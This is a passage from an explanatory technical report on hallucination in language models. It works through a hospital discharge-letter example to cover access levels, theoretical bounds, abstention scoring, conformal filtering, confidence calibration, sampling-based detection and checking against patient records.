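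The main obstacle is often hardware. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up about 1 terabyte at one byte per parameter. A hospital may not want to buy and maintain machines with enough memory to run it.

The hospital could instead pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model. The host then decides what to return. If it offers token probabilities but no activations, the hospital would have grey-box access even though the weights are public. The hospital could still obtain activations for a particular letter by running the same prompt and text through its own copy of the model. The activations will match only if the copy is the same version with the same compression, and the prompt includes any instructions the host adds.

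The table shows what developers can get from each model. "No" means that the provider has withdrawn the feature or advises against using it, and "unconfirmed" means that the developer should test for it or ask the provider.

| Model | Token probabilities | Temperature control | Several samples in one request | Readable reasoning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | No | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No |
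| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Possibly, with reasoning off | Possibly, with reasoning off | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Unconfirmed | No | Unconfirmed | Summary | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | No | No | In Agent Studio | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 4 | Unconfirmed | No | No | In Agent Studio | Unconfirmed |
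| Open-weight model run by a host | Depends on host | Depends on host | Depends on host | Depends on host | Depends on host |
| Open-weight model on own hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model reasons in text | Yes |

A hospital that rents one of the leading closed models should therefore plan for black-box access unless its own tests show that it has more.

### Using a second model as an inspector

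A developer can also run a closed model's output through an open-weight model, the inspector, which produces its own token probabilities and activations as it processes the text. The hospital could give the inspector the patient's record followed by the finished letter. If the dose is 2.5 mg in the record but begins with "5" in the letter, the inspector might assign that "5" a probability of only 0.04, and the hospital could send the letter for review.

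That figure describes the inspector, not the model that wrote the letter. The inspector would produce 0.04 whether the closed model had given "5" a probability of 0.62 or 0.99, because the inspector receives the same text in both cases. The figure therefore cannot show whether the closed model nearly wrote 2.5 mg. An inspector may also make the same mistake as the closed model, for example by giving 5 mg a high probability because that is the usual dose.

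A closed model can serve a similar purpose. In November 2026, according to Releasebot, Google released Gemini Decision 1, which makes yes/no and other structured decisions about text, images and other material. The hospital could use it to check whether the record supports the dose in the letter. Google describes its decisions as calibrated, but that would apply to Decision 1's confidence in its own judgement, not to the confidence of the model that wrote the letter.

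### How to check access

The same setting can behave differently depending on how a request reaches the model. Many developers send requests through a gateway, which forwards them to models from several providers. According to the documentation for the gateway LiteLLM, a non-default temperature returns an error on Claude Fable 5.1. By contrast, OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says temperature is ignored on Claude Sonnet 5. Neon lists temperature as available for Gemini 4 Argon at one of its addresses but not at another.

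Automated lists of features can also be wrong or incomplete. EvoLink (2026) reported that in July OpenRouter still listed temperature as a supported setting for Gemini 3.6 Flash, although the model ignored it. Anthropic's *Models overview* explains how to request a list of each Claude model's capabilities, but cautions that the API may still reject a setting the list marks as supported.

Developers in the OpenAI forum discussion tested the models. On GPT-5.2, one form of request returned the probability of each chosen token. Another succeeded but returned no probabilities, and a third, which asked for two or more alternative tokens at each position, caused a server error. Testing only one form would not have shown how the others behaved.

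The hospital can run a similar check with invented patient data. It first sends a plain request that works and notes the date, exact model name, any gateway, and reasoning effort. It then adds one feature at a time and records whether each is returned, refused or silently ignored.

| Signal | What to request | Returned | Silently ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Logprobs for each token and five alternatives | Logprobs and alternatives are present | The answer arrives without them |
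| Temperature | A random three-digit number, 20 times at the lowest setting and 20 times at the highest | Answers vary much more at the highest setting | Answers vary about equally at both |
| Several samples | Three answers to one request | Three answers arrive | One answer arrives |
| Reasoning | The reasoning behind a short calculation | Readable steps or a summary arrive | Only the answer or an encrypted block arrives |
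| Fine-tuning | A small tuning job that teaches an unusual sign-off | The tuned model uses the sign-off | The job finishes but the model behaves as before |

An error that names the setting counts as a refusal. A general server error may be temporary, so the hospital should retry before it records a result. For temperature, 20 answers at each setting will reveal a large difference but may miss a small one.

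The hospital should repeat the check whenever it changes the model or gateway, and also on a schedule, because a provider can replace the model behind an unchanged name. According to Releasebot, Google will start sending requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon on 15 December 2026. A hospital that uses Argon will also have to measure the hallucination rate again, even if every signal still works.

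## Theory of what can be guaranteed about errors

A measured hallucination rate applies to one model and one sample of outputs. Mathematical results can cover untested models and letters, but only where their assumptions hold. The hospital's two tasks, drafting the letter and answering patients' questions, differ greatly in how well they meet those assumptions.

### Why a calibrated model errs on rare facts

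Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model which predicts text well must generate some falsehoods, even if its training text contains none. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no rule can predict.

If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text appear exactly once, a standard statistical estimate is that about 20% of future birthday statements will be new, meaning absent from that text. A calibrated model, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, generates statements about as often as they occur in natural text, so it gives new birthday statements a total probability of about 20%. The training text does not show which of them are true, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person, so nearly all of that 20% is hallucination. A model that only repeated its training text would avoid these errors, but it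 would not be calibrated, because it would give new statements no probability.

With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training text, their simplest bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false ones) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples, that each contains at most one such fact and no errors, that the model receives no prompt, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true on average. According to *Innovation* (2026), it follows that a calibrated model must hallucinate if the probability of unseen facts exceeds the error terms, and that its hallucination rate is then roughly equal to that probability.

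The bound does not apply equally to all facts. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear many times in training, or on arithmetic, which follows rules. The advice against taking ibuprofen with apixaban probably appears often enough to belong to the first group. They also find no clear statistical argument that a model must contradict a document it has been given, because a developer can check the output against the document and filter out the mistakes. The theory therefore does not make the 5 mg error in the discharge letter unavoidable.

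### Generating a true statement and recognising one

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument beyond arbitrary facts by linking generation to a yes/no test. Half of the test's statements are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are random errors. The model's own probabilities serve as the classifier, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The classifier can go wrong in two ways:

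- It accepts a share *a* of the errors. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/E, so it generates them with a total probability of at least *a*.
- It rejects a share *b* of valid text. If the model is calibrated, it generates low-probability statements about as often as they occur in natural text, which is *b*. At most V/E of this can be valid, where V is the number of valid statements, because each has a probability of at most 1/E. The remainder, at least *b* − V/E, consists of errors.

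The classifier's misclassification rate is (*a* + *b*)/2, so adding the two amounts gives:

generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model generates high-probability statements and how often they occur in natural text. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.5%. If the misclassification rate is 10% and δ is 1%, the model must err on at least 2 × 10 − 0.5 − 1 = 18.5% of its answers.

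A high misclassification rate can have several causes. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern that a model could learn. In other cases the model is poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. The bound therefore falls when a better model can more easily tell correct answers from errors.

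### How abstention avoids the conclusion

These bounds apply to calibrated models, and a model can avoid errors by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the program almost never produces most of what people write, which makes δ large.

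They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, where they learn to predict text. That stage favours a small δ, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can increase δ. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The hospital's assistant can likewise decline questions about obscure herbal remedies, though it then answers fewer questions.

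### A scoring rule that rewards abstention

A test that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing, as the birthday example showed. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and scoring a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and an error −t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

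Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t.

At t = 0.9, the penalty for an error is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. An answer that is 95% likely to be correct has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so the model should give it. At exactly 90%, the expected score is zero. The table shows how an answer with an 80% chance of being correct scores at different thresholds.

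| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score at p = 0.8 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule multiplied by 1 − t, so a correct answer scores 1 − t and an error scores −t.

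*Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) relates the rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. With only two possible answers, the more likely one is correct at least half the time, so abstaining brings no gain at thresholds up to 0.5. A hospital that wants its assistant to decline some yes/no questions about medicines needs a threshold above 0.5.

The rule gives a model a reason to abstain but no knowledge of p, and stating the rule in a prompt may have little effect. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention but lowered it by 0.8 percentage points,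 so the models were responding largely to the wording rather than the value of t.

Larger models may do better. Moon cites a 2026 version of Kalai and colleagues' paper in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold t rose. At t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, however, all four still scored worse than a model that always abstains. A developer who needs a particular threshold should therefore apply it outside the model, to a confidence estimate tested on similar questions.

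### Whether automatic detection is possible

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether a detector can learn to recognise hallucinations from examples. The detector is given a list of possible worlds, each a set of true statements, but is not told which one is real. It receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It succeeds if, after some finite time, it is always right about whether the model ever hallucinates.

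They proved that such a detector exists only if a learner could identify the real world from true statements alone, which is impossible for most collections of worlds. Suppose a model produces every statement on an endless list, and either the whole list is true or only some finite part of it is. If the whole list is true, the detector must eventually settle on "no hallucinations". But the examples of true statements it has seen by then could be the only true ones, in which case the model does hallucinate. The detector can't tell whether a statement missing from its examples is false or just hasn't come up yet.

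Labelled errors remove this difficulty. If the detector is given every possible statement in turn, each correctly marked true or false, it only has to check whether the model would produce any of the false ones. Karbasi and colleagues proved that this works for every countable collection of worlds. A hospital that wants to train a detector should therefore keep the faulty drafts its pharmacists find, with the errors marked, as well as the good letters.

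The result does not show how many labelled errors are enough or what happens when some labels are wrong, which matters in practice because even trained annotators make mistakes. The theory concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, while the hospital needs to know whether a particular letter is wrong. The impossibility result does not apply to checking a dose against the record, because the record determines which doses count as correct.

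### Claims that hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) makes the broader claim that every language model a computer can run will hallucinate on some inputs. The proof uses diagonalisation, and one version starts by numbering all possible models and all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 1's or model 2's answer, and so on. Model 20 is therefore wrong on question 20 and every question after it. More training cannot prevent this, because the improved model is also on the list. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses a similar argument to call hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional".

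In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the proof but reject that practical conclusion, because infinitely many questions can have a tiny combined probability. If users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, they ask question 20 or a later one about once in 524,000 times. Suzuki and colleagues proved that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired, given some knowledge of how long the inputs are. They did not show that any current model has enough data.

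The worst-case argument has little force for a single bounded task, because it needs an endless supply of questions and correct answers chosen to make the models fail. For example, the dose in a patient's record is fixed before the model writes anything, so a program that copies the field will match it every time. The argument is more relevant to an assistant that accepts any question, since no developer can promise that such an assistant will never be wrong.

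### Removing claims until an error target is met

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses checked examples to set a limit on how often later outputs will be wrong. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies it to text by splitting an answer into claims, scoring each claim for confidence, and removing those below a threshold. The method needs only black-box access to the model, because the scores can come from how often a claim recurs in repeated answers.

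Suppose pharmacists check nine of the assistant's answers to patients' questions. For each answer, the hospital notes the highest score of any false claim, or 0 if there are none. A threshold at that level would have removed every false claim from the answer. In order, the nine values are:

0, 0, 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.42, 0.55, 0.70, 0.88

The hospital wants at least 80% of filtered answers to be free of false claims, so the permitted error rate α is 0.2. With n checked answers, the threshold is the value whose position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. The hospital has nine checked answers, so the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth value is 0.70. When the assistant answers a new question, the hospital keeps only the claims that score above 0.70.

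| Claim in the new answer | Score | 80% target (threshold 0.70) | 90% target (threshold 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban makes blood clot less easily. | 0.97 | Keep | Keep |
| You can take paracetamol with apixaban. | 0.91 | Keep | Keep |
| Ibuprofen increases the chance of bleeding. | 0.74 | Keep | Remove |
| This herbal tea is safe with apixaban. | 0.52 | Remove | Remove |

The guarantee comes from ranking the thresholds that the answers need. If the new answer comes from the same source as the nine checked ones, the threshold it needs is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. At least 80% of the time, it falls in one of the first eight places, and the chosen threshold then removes every false claim from the new answer.

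Filtering to meet the 90% target removes a true and important warning about ibuprofen. The guarantee covers only false claims that remain, so an empty answer counts as a success. For a 95% target, the hospital would need the tenth of nine values, which doesn't exist, so it would have to remove everything. It needs at least 19 checked answers before it can keep any text at that target.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 annotated questions from each of three datasets. For short biographies, the share of answers with no false claims rose from under a third to about 80%, but the filter removed around half of the claims. For mathematics problems, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the filter removed only about 10% of claims. Results also varied with the examples used to set the threshold, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so a hospital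 with a small sample could fall well below its target.

Filtering claims one by one can also break an argument, for example by removing a patient's kidney result but keeping the advice based on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by keeping a claim only if its support is also kept. According to *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), that approach relies on knowing how the claims depend on one another, which may not be possible in practice.

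### What the guarantee requires, and whom it covers

The ranking argument requires the checked cases and the later ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This condition fails if the hospital checks answers about common drugs and then opens the assistant to a specialist clinic, or if the provider replaces the model after the checking.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested such mismatches. When they set the threshold using claims from GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a smaller model, the share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. The share also fell when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar falsehoods to the calibration data brought the share back to the target but left many more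 answers empty.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average across cases. Suppose 90% of questions concern common medicines and the rest concern rare ones. After filtering, 95% of answers about common medicines are free of false claims, compared with 45% of answers about rare medicines. The overall rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. The hospital meets its target, but 55% of the filtered answers about rare medicines contain a false claim.

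Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found this kind of gap in biographies, where the standard method did worse for people whose Wikipedia pages had few readers. An exact guarantee for individual cases is impossible without strong assumptions about the data, but a developer can get one for groups chosen in advance. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also takes this approach, with groups such as types of medical question. The hospital could define groups by medicine or kidney function, but it would need enough checked answers in each group.

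Cherian and colleagues also let the level of the guarantee vary between questions so that most of each answer can be kept. For a question about shingles vaccination, filtering to meet a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while filtering to meet a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. The fuller answer is more informative, but few hospitals would accept a 63% guarantee for advice about medicines.

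*SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods for fact-checking, suggests combining conformal methods with formal verification. Formal verification proves that a system meets a written specification in every case the specification covers. In the hospital, it would suit the program that compares doses with the record, and conformal filtering would suit patients' questions, because the hospital cannot write down every correct answer to them in advance.

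## Experiments on methods that use only text

Conformal filtering needs a confidence score for every claim, and a hospital with black-box access has to get those scores from text alone. The hospital can ask the model how sure it is or compare several of the model's answers, neither of which requires outside evidence. It can also check the output against a source such as the patient's record.

### Asking the model how confident it is

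The signal that needs the least extra computation is a confidence score that the model states with its answer, such as "95% confident". The score should be well calibrated and lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A model that gives every answer a score of 80% and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help find the errors.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. They used the Brier score, which compares the stated confidence p with the outcome y (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong):

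Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. Guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% gives 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than such guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all of its stated confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

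Models tend to be most overconfident on hard tasks, where a warning would be most useful. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. In one task, the models were given a person's sex and current age, and had to guess the age at which the person would die and state the probability that the guess was within a given margin. For a margin of one year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6% according to US life tables. On the easiest tasks, the models were underconfident.

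Other studies report worse results. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a research programme that rated stated confidence as invalid in all seven frontier models it covered. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of a single task, confidence was either misleading or unrelated to correctness in five of six frontier models. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a confidence score was a better indicator of which model had answered than of whether the answer was correct.

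The choice of questions may explain part of this disagreement. *ConfidenceBench* mixes calculations with questions such as what colour a particular street kiosk was on a particular day, so a model can score well by recognising the kinds of question it can't answer. The hospital has a harder task, because it needs to tell right doses from wrong ones when both answer the same kind of question.

Reinforcement learning can make stated confidence less well calibrated, as with GPT-4's probabilities, according to *Position* (2026). *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several remedies, including prompting the model to consider alternative answers before it gives a number and averaging the number over several responses. The hospital should still compare stated confidence with pharmacists' labels on its own drafts before it relies on either remedy.

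### Comparing repeated answers

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) assumes that a model will repeat facts it knows and vary details it has made up. To check a discharge letter this way, the hospital would:

1. Have the model write the letter.
2. Send the same prompt again to get N further drafts.
3. Ask a model, for each sentence of the letter and each further draft, whether the draft supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5.
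4. Average these values for each sentence.

The risk score for a sentence is therefore:

risk = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

Suppose the letter gives the apixaban dose as 5 mg twice daily. Of ten further drafts, six agree, three give 2.5 mg, and one produces an unclear reply in step 3. The score is (6 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.35. With a threshold of 0.3, the sentence would go to a pharmacist.

If the letter had correctly given 2.5 mg, the same ten drafts would have produced a score of (3 × 0 + 6 × 1 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.65. The correct dose looks riskier than the wrong one because the score measures agreement with the model's usual answer. The hospital can use the score to find unstable facts, but not to decide which version is right.

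A true detail can also score badly if the other drafts omit it. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) warns that sampling is unsuitable where several different answers are valid. Sampling therefore suits details with one correct value, such as a date or the prescribed dose of apixaban, better than a narrative of the hospital stay, which can be written well in many ways.

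The original experiments used biographies written by GPT-3, with 20 further samples at a temperature of 1.0. Four samples worked nearly as well. That result is an average over many sentences, so a hospital worried about one dangerous error may want more samples. If the model wrongly writes 5 mg in 67% of samples, as in the earlier example, four further samples will all repeat the error about 20% of the time, and 20 will all repeat it about 0.03% of the time.

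More elaborate ways of scoring agreement among samples probably won't help much. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on labelled examples to estimate the best performance any method could achieve using only this agreement. The best existing formulas came close to that estimate on two sets of factual questions.

Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, avoid repeated sampling. They fit one set of equations to correct answers and another to hallucinated ones. Each set predicts the embedding of an answer's next token from the embedding of the current token. The method flags a new answer if the set fitted to hallucinated answers predicts its embeddings sufficiently better than the other set does.

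This method needs only one response and no lookup, but it requires labelled examples, and two of the three test sets were small (32 biographies and 100 responses). It also seems poorly suited to the apixaban error, because it doesn't use the record and a letter with the wrong dose reads almost exactly like one with the right dose.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Sampling fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They had each model answer a question once with its most likely tokens and then 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and the other 15 all meant the same thing, they counted the error as self-consistent.

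In a comparison of Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. Sampling can therefore catch a smaller share of larger models' errors.

Tan and colleagues also tested semantic entropy, which measures how much the samples differ in meaning. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The drop follows almost directly from the definition, because semantic entropy rates an answer as safe when all the samples agree. It rates some correct answers as less safe because their samples vary more.

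The 5 mg dose could easily be an error of this kind, because it is the usual dose. If the model writes it in 99% of drafts, ten drafts will all give the same dose about 90% of the time.

A different model may not make the same mistake. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues exploited this by reading the second model's activations, but Xue and colleagues tested a version that needs only text. Each model answers the question several times, and a smaller model measures how far the answers support one another. A weighted average then combines two kinds of disagreement:

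risk = (1 − λ) × disagreement within the first model + λ × disagreement between the models

Suppose the first model gives 5 mg in all ten drafts and the second gives 2.5 mg in all ten. Disagreement is 0 within the first model and 1 between the models, so with λ = 0.5 the risk is 0.5. Sampling from the first model alone would have given a risk of 0.

Checking answers against a second model, Llama-3-70B, raised AUROC by up to about 0.10 on two sets of questions and 0.07 on a third. A weaker second model sometimes helped too. The main drawback is the extra computation. When a model with 70 billion parameters checks one with 7 billion, the check takes about ten times as much computation as sampling from the smaller model alone.

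Xue and colleagues suggest saving money by calling the second model only when the first model's answers are moderately inconsistent. This kept 95% of the improvement with 13.5% to 28% fewer calls to the second model. It would not suit the hospital, because it accepts any answer that the first model repeats consistently enough, so the second model would never receive the letters in which every draft has 5 mg. The hospital would do better to ask the second model for every dose, even if it can afford only one answer each time.

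The 9.6% figure comes from general science and trivia questions, and the overlap may be larger for the usual dose of a common drug.

### Sampling without temperature control

Researchers set the temperature in the published experiments, but several leading closed models no longer let users do so. Repeated requests may still produce different drafts, but a threshold from a paper that sampled at a temperature of 1.0 does not clearly apply when the provider controls the sampling. The hospital therefore has to set its threshold using its own labelled drafts, and reset it whenever the model changes.

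Changing the prompt can also produce variation. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) combined rephrased questions with answers from a second model. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (Joo, Min and colleagues, 2025) added an expression of uncertainty and found that models' responses stayed consistent when they were factual but not when they were false. The hospital could ask for the dose in two or three separate questions, or present the sections of the record in a different order. This might expose a misreading that depends on the wording or layout, but not an error that the model makes with every version of the prompt.

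### Checking each sentence against a source

A source can reveal an error that the model repeats every time. In a test in *SelfCheckGPT*, comparing sentences with a source passage worked better than comparing them with the model's own samples.

One tool for the comparison is an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether a source supports a sentence. Many also distinguish sentences that the source contradicts from those it neither supports nor contradicts. Given the record entry "apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily" and the sentence "Your apixaban dose is 5 mg twice daily", such a model should label the sentence a contradiction. These models can be small enough to run on the hospital's own computers, but they make mistakes. In *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports*, Thomas, Varma and colleagues (2025) report 80% accuracy for one designed for radiology.

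A judge model is a general language model that receives the source, the output and written instructions for comparing them. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o's judgements with those of clinical experts on 1,036 pairs of texts from hospital notes. GPT-4o recognised 96% of the pairs that the experts considered supported, but the experts disagreed with 14% of its "supported" judgements. Wrongly marking a pair as supported is the more dangerous mistake for the hospital, because it lets an unsupported statement through. The experts didn't always agree with each other either (kappa 0.67). A current model may do better than GPT-4o, and the hospital can test this on letters that pharmacists have already labelled.

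Developers can also train a specialized model. Xu and colleagues trained their HAD models on about 90,000 synthetic examples to detect, locate and correct hallucinations in a single pass. These models generally outperformed existing methods, including on FaithBench. The FaithBench result is reassuring because its errors come from real summaries, while the models were trained on artificial errors.

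### Splitting an answer into claims

A judge that reads a whole letter has to find one wrong number among many correct statements. Claim-checking pipelines make this easier by splitting the text into claims and checking each one separately. FActScore (2023) did this for biographies and reported the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. SAFE (2024) replaced Wikipedia with web searches.

Later systems adapted the approach to particular kinds of evidence. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks text against a patient's record. It splits the text into statements and the record into facts, then searches for the facts most relevant to each statement, up to 50 in the best version. A judge model then labels the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. For "Your apixaban dose is 5 mg twice daily", the search should find the prescription for 2.5 mg, and the judge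 should label the statement "not supported".

Chung and colleagues tested *VeriFact* on summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements, and further review settled difficult cases. On summaries written by a language model, the best versions of *VeriFact* agreed with the final labels on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of smaller claims. Clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of smaller claims.

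Most statements in the AI-written summaries were supported, so a checker could miss many errors and still agree with most labels. These figures therefore don't show that the system detects errors as well as a clinician does. The clinicians also agreed much less about errors. Their agreement was only 34% on AI-written claims that at least one of them had marked as not supported. Some drop was inevitable, because this subset excludes the claims that all three clinicians considered supported.

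Splitting can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and several conditions they had ruled out, including an infection around the eyes. The splitter produced the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no sign of the eye infection, which makes no sense. A similar mistake could hide a wrong dose. Suppose the record lists 2.5 mg of apixaban and 5 mg of the heart drug bisoprolol, but the letter says "apixaban and bisoprolol, 5 mg and 2.5 mg", which swaps the doses. If the splitter pairs the numbers with the wrong drugs, it will produce "apixaban 2.5 mg", which matches the record and passes the check.

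A splitter can also drop claims, which the judge then never checks. Munnangi and colleagues had four models split 2,168 clinical notes. On discharge summaries, one model produced 1.55 facts per sentence and another 0.60. When experts reviewed a sample of 20 splits, only one captured everything in the original note. The best models rarely invented facts, so the main problem was missing information. Belikova and Rykov add that the size of the claims and the rule for leaving out unverifiable ones also change the denominator of the final score. A hospital's measured hallucination rate can therefore change when it switches splitters, even if the letters stay the same.

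Retrieval can fail as well. *VeriFact*'s agreement with clinicians rose as it retrieved more facts, and was still rising at 50. If a summary gives an outdated dose of "apixaban 5 mg", and the search returns the old note but misses the current prescription, the judge will approve the wrong dose. Outdated entries are common in hospital records because staff copy old text into new notes, and *VeriFact* treats everything in the record as true. It also checks only what the summary includes, so it can't detect a missing medicine.

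Errors accumulate along the pipeline. Suppose the splitter preserves 95% of wrong doses, the search finds the right entry for 90% of those, and the judge flags 95% of the conflicts it receives. The pipeline then catches 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 81% of wrong doses. False alarms also accumulate across claims. If the judge rejects 3% of correct claims, a correct letter with 20 claims has a 1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

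The simple program that compares doses with the record avoids most of these problems, so the hospital needs the pipeline mainly for the narrative parts of the letter.

### Mitigations that need no access to the model

A developer can also make hallucinations less common without access to the model's internals. In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) list retrieval and prompt design among the main options, and criticise earlier surveys for paying too little attention to the limits of these methods.

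**Supplying sources.** When a patient asks about ibuprofen, the hospital's software can find the relevant NHS page and add it to the prompt. The model then doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training, and the hospital can check the answer against the page. The model can still make errors, though. In RAGTruth, the models that hallucinated all had the source material in their prompts.

**Requiring quotations.** The prompt can require an exact quotation for each claim, and a simple program can check that the quotation appears in the source. This catches invented quotations with very little computation, but it doesn't show that the quotation supports the claim. If the model quotes "apixaban 5 mg" from last year's notes, the quotation will pass the check even if the dose has since changed. For doses, the program should accept quotations only from the current prescription.

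**A second pass.** The hospital can ask a model to review the draft and correct it. This can turn right statements into wrong ones, and the risk grows as the first draft gets better. Suppose the assistant produces 1,000 claims, of which 40 are wrong. If the second pass corrects 60% of the wrong claims, it removes 24 errors. If it also spoils 3% of the 960 correct claims, it adds about 29, leaving 45 errors instead of 40. In general, a second pass helps only if:

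share wrong × share of wrong claims corrected > share right × share of right claims spoiled

In this example, the model must introduce errors into less than 2.5% of the correct claims. This may be difficult in a second pass without new evidence. Michael and colleagues found that models tended to be overconfident when they rated answers supplied to them, about half of which were false.

Evidence reduces the risk of deleting a true statement but doesn't remove it. In one summary, *VeriFact* rejected a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, because the diagnosis wasn't in the facts it had retrieved. If the diagnosis was elsewhere in the record, an automatic correction would have deleted a true statement. The hospital can limit this risk by having the second pass only flag claims and leaving the changes to a doctor.

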